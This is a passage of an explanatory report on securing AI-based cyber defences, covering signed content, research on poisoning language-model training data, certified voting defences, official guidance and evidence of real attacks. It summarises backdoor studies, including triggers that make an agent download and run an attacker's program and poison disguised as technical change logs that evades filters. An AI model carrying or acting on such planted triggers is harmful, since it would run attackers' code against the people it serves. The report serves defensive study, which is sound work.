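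Finding a watermark is more informative than finding none, at least in an identity check. An honest applicant has little reason to submit a generated selfie, so a watermark would be strong evidence of fraud, although photo-editing tools could add marks to some genuine selfies. The check is cheap and would catch careless criminals, but others would switch to generators without a detectable watermark once they learned of it.

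Supporters of content credentials argue that signatures mainly let honest sources prove who they are. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* argues that a record is more trustworthy when it begins when the content is made. A forger can leave out a signature, but can't normally produce a valid one in another organisation's name without stealing its key or exploiting a flaw. If an organisation knows that its own cameras or regular partners always sign their content, it can reject unsigned content attributed to them.

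This reply is convincing for sources a defender already knows but much weaker for strangers, because most honest strangers don't sign their material either. A defender who rejected all unsigned material would lose most ordinary customers and the early warnings on social media.

### Which security data can be signed

Signing suits a camera feed when the defender owns the camera. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard extends signing to segments of live video, according to Wondrasek. If the key is inside the camera, video that an intruder inserts further along the network will lack a valid signature. Signing is harder to use for remote identity checks because the applicant owns the device. A bank could accept signed video from phones that support signing, but it would need another way to check everyone else. It would also still need a liveness test to catch a deepfake played on a screen in front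 of the phone's camera.

Threat reports from companies and government agencies are probably the easiest files to protect with signatures. The publisher signs the file once, and every recipient can check that nobody has altered it. This would help with the forgeries that were hardest for VeraCTI, genuine reports with a few changed details. Software could detect the change without judging any of the claims, provided the publisher was known to sign every report. Signing would not have stopped the flood of invented reports to curl, since the senders could have signed their own reports and created a new identity after each ban.

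An organisation can sign its logs too, preferably by sending each batch promptly to a separate machine that signs and stores it. An intruder who later takes over the server can't then rewrite earlier entries without detection. But the signature covers whatever the server recorded, including a browser name that contains a prompt injection, so it proves that the server received the text but not that the text is safe for a language model to read. An intruder who controls the server can also send false entries for signing.

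Training files need signatures both when they are collected and when the dataset is finished. Whoever assembles the dataset can sign the finished version so that later users can detect swapped files or altered labels, as the official advice covered in the next section recommends. This doesn't protect against poison added before the signing. For that, each file would need a record of who supplied it and who chose its label, but a malware collection can't require signed submissions without losing many of its samples. The collector can instead sign each file's arrival time and antivirus verdicts. This wouldn't correct wrong labels, but it would let an operator find and remove everything from one account after discovering an attack.

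Watermarks and signed records help least with ordinary email and network traffic from outsiders. Many emails already carry a DKIM signature, but the fake OpenAI message had a valid one too. Certificates can identify a server or a known partner on a network connection, but a public website has to accept requests from unknown users.

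## Guarantees against poisoned training data

Signing a dataset doesn't remove poison already in it, so anyone who trains on data from outsiders needs to know how much poison a model can tolerate. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that for one kind of backdoor, the number of poisoned documents mattered and their percentage of the training data hardly did. Earlier research on language models had assumed that the percentage mattered.

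### 250 documents

The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest learned from 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

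The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, which few attackers could plant. A larger dataset also draws on more websites, so the attacker has more places to put the same 250 documents.

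Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. It may also matter that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model has learned about it.

The percentage still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

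Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. They prove that if the training objective depended smoothly on ε, *a* would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that users would soon notice. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it. They didn't test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

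Another of their experiments is closer to how a security company might adapt an existing model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. None of the experiments involved recognising malware or network attacks.

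### Surviving later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program when the trigger appeared. They poisoned the initial training data of three models and also carried out the later training, using only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

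One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the fully trained agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training data | Tasks on which the backdoor worked |
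|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

Training on clean data doesn't remove every backdoor. At the 0.1% rate, the file path triggered the command in 50.9% of single attempts, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. But 250 documents had no effect in any of the five settings where researchers tried that number. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to a simple behaviour measured before later training, and an attacker with a more ambitious goal may need thousands of times as many documents. The results for 50,000 documents or fewer each come from a single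 training run, so small differences between them mean little.

The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a change log that stated the attacker's rule as fact. Imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour worked on only 3.2% of tasks with the file path, compared with 92.7% for the technical writing. A filter that searched for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more dangerous documents. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, since the backdoor does no harm until the agent acts.

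Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but this doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text planted in public discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Later training may more easily correct a bias that appears in ordinary answers than a response to a trigger that the clean data never contains.

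### A vote that few files can change

Testing a defence against known attacks can't show that it will stop a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a particular verdict, whatever the poisoned examples contain.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proves such a guarantee for a simple method. The operator divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote on every new file. A fixed formula assigns each training file to a part using only that file's contents, so adding a file can't move any other file to a different part. Training must also produce the same model every time it runs on the same data.

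An attacker who inserts one file changes one part, and so at most one model and one vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. With *n*₁ votes for the winner and *n*₂ for the runner-up, the verdict is certain to survive

⌊(n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2⌋

inserted files, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the operator subtracts one from the gap first.

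Suppose 51 models vote 41 to 10 that a file is malicious. Inserting 15 files into the training data can change at most 15 votes, so even in the worst case the verdict holds, 26 to 25. A sixteenth file could reverse it. Altering an existing file counts as removing one and inserting another, so the verdict is guaranteed to hold against only seven altered files.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't work without poisoned training data. That condition can fail for malware, as it did in Mingyue Yang and colleagues' test, where the trigger pattern alone often fooled an unpoisoned classifier. The guarantee is also only that poisoning won't change the verdict, which may be wrong even without poisoning.

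### The cost in accuracy

Tolerating more poison requires more models, which leaves less data for each. Jieshuai Yang and colleagues misled malware detectors with poison that made up 0.06% of the training data per target, or 600 files in a collection of 1,000,000. To withstand that many, the winning verdict must lead by about 1,200 votes. Even if the models always agreed, the operator would need about 1,200 of them, each trained on about 830 files. If only 80% of the models voted for the right answer, the operator would need about 2,000, each trained on 500 files.

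Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets. The fourth column shows how many training images an attacker could insert or delete while the method still guaranteed correct answers on half of the test images.

| Images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
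| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so easy to recognise that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples. The method withstood changes equal to about 0.8% of that training set, well above the share in the malware attack. On CIFAR-10, it withstood changes equal to at most nine of the 50,000 images, or 0.018%. Using more models on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy and also weakened the guarantee, because poorly trained models disagreed, which narrowed the gaps in the vote.

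A malware detector could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how many files it needs to learn from. These accuracy figures all come from tests on images. In malware detection, six defences did little to stop Jieshuai Yang and colleagues' attack, including one of this general kind.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* examples to learn, a dataset of *N* examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N*/*n*, whatever the training method. If this is true, voting among models trained on separate parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Suppose a malware detector needs 10,000 files to become accurate. A million files are enough to train 100 such detectors, and even a unanimous vote among them survives only about 50 poisoned files, or 0.005% of the data.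 A learning method that needed fewer files would improve the guarantee more than a better way of counting votes.

An operator could also base the guarantee on the number of corrupt accounts, rather than corrupt files, by putting all the files from one account into the same part of the training data. A corrupt account could then change only one vote, however many files it uploaded. Levine and Feizi didn't test this, and it would fail against an attacker who could open accounts freely.

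### Newer guarantees

Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each training example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the two leading answers, which improves on both earlier methods. A run-off can't help a detector that only chooses between "malicious" and "harmless", because the first round already has just two candidates.

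Guarantees against wrong labels are much stronger than those against inserted files. In another version of Levine and Feizi's method, every model learns from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels. But the proof assumes the attacker can't add or alter images. Someone who uploads doctored files to an antivirus service changes both the files and their labels, so this guarantee wouldn't apply.

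*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee against wrong labels by looking inside each model to calculate how many it would take to change that model's vote. The basic proof assumes that one is always enough, which is usually too pessimistic. In the 41-to-10 example, an attacker has to change 16 votes. If each vote took at least three wrong labels to change, the attacker would need at least 48, so the verdict would survive 47 instead of 15. On CIFAR-10, ten models analysed this way withstood up to 26.5% more wrong labels than 1,000 models under the basic proof. The main results are for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks, which make the exact calculation possible.

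Other researchers have extended voting to text and graphs. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats the choice of each token in a text as a separate vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies voting to graphs, which record items and the links between them. When an attacker could change both labels and links, the smaller datasets could support only about ten models, and the method gave hardly any useful guarantee against even one change.

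### Defences without a proof

Most operators will rely on simpler defences, such as a filter that removes training examples that look unusual. The filter has to learn what normal data looks like, and an attacker may be able to influence what it learns. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) studied a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. If the attacker couldn't influence the filter, the classifier's error rate could not exceed 7%. When the filter learned from data that was 30% poisoned, the attacker raised the error rate to 40%.

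Filters also work better against broad attacks than narrow ones. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020) reports a filter that caught up to 99.23% of poisoning aimed at whole malware families but did worse when the attacker wanted to protect a single file.

A trusted validation set contains examples whose labels people have checked, and outsiders can't add to it. The operator tests each retrained model on this set before deploying it. Like other performance checks, this test can miss a targeted attack. The largest fall in average F1 score in Jieshuai Yang and colleagues' test was 0.15 percentage points. If a detector's accuracy on 10,000 validation files fell by that much from 97.4%, it would make about 15 errors on top of the usual 260, which is about as much variation as chance alone would typically produce.

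A validation set is more useful if it includes a company's own software and the malware it most fears, because the company would then notice if a retrained model classified any of those files differently. The company still can't include malware that nobody has seen yet, or test for a trigger it doesn't know about.

Data versioning keeps a dated copy of the training data and of each model trained on it. If someone discovers poison, the operator can roll back to an earlier model, remove the bad files and retrain. Versioning doesn't detect poison, and a rollback helps only if the older copy is clean. An attacker who adds poison slowly, as in the Abilene tests, may have contaminated months of copies. Going back that far also discards what the detector has since learned about new malware.

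The amount of computing needed for retraining depends heavily on the model. Hu and colleagues' largest model initially took 4.5 days to train on 16 high-end processors, and it is tiny compared with leading commercial models. A company that only adapts someone else's language model can redo its own training, but not the developer's. Dividing the data among many models reduces the retraining needed, because each file affects only one of them. After finding 16 poisoned files, the operator in the earlier example would have to retrain at most 16 of the 51 models.

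### Official advice

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends choosing reliable sources, recording where data came from, using cryptographic hashes to check that it hasn't changed, and signing each authorised revision. It also advises operators to look for anomalies before training and, where feasible, to store data in a signed database that allows additions but not changes to older entries.

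Checking data against published hashes works well against tampering after collection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an estimate that someone could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The dataset lists the images' web addresses, not the images themselves, so whoever controls an address can change what later users download. If the publisher also supplied a hash of each original image, users could detect the substitution.

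Hashes make versioning more reliable, because an operator who rolls back can check that nobody has altered the older copy. They can't protect against malware samples or network traffic that arrive already poisoned.

### How common poisoning is

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls data poisoning "a major strategic vulnerability". Hershkovitz argues that an attacker may only need to place false material where it will probably end up in future models' training data, without breaking into a protected system or persuading anyone directly. The effect can stay dormant until a crisis, and defenders have to spend far more on finding and removing the material than the attacker spent on planting it.

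In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that corrupting data is a possible military strategy because armed forces increasingly use AI to support decisions, including the choice of targets. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* considers how the United States might secretly use data poisoning against an adversary's AI, and warns that the country must defend its own systems against it.

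These arguments show why a state might want to poison data, but the public evidence that anyone has done so successfully is thin. Hershkovitz presents four main cases:

- In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed how it behaved. This was a real attack on a deployed system, but it happened in public and was obvious.
- The work on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023 was research into what an attacker could do. Souly and colleagues cite its estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical training set for language models.
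- The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, has placed manipulated material in open sources, including Wikipedia. Hershkovitz says that models may later absorb it, which is weaker than showing that it changed a particular model.
- The poisoning of a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin was a research study.

None of the four cases involves a cyber-defence system. The closest confirmed case is the 2013 attack on Microsoft's antivirus software, in which planted files led an automated system to write a bad signature. Hershkovitz's statement that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" is fair about what is technically possible, but these cases don't show that poisoning is common.

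The lack of cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. The 2013 attack came to light because customers' printer software stopped working. An attack that makes a detector miss one piece of malware causes no such disruption, and investigators who later find the malware may assume that the detector made a mistake. Attacks may also really be rare, because attackers have easier options. Altering a file until it passes requires no access to training data and works immediately. Both explanations fit the public record. Companies that keep dated copies of their training data could help settle the matter by checking, after each serious miss, whether near-copies of the malware had entered the data labelled "harmless".
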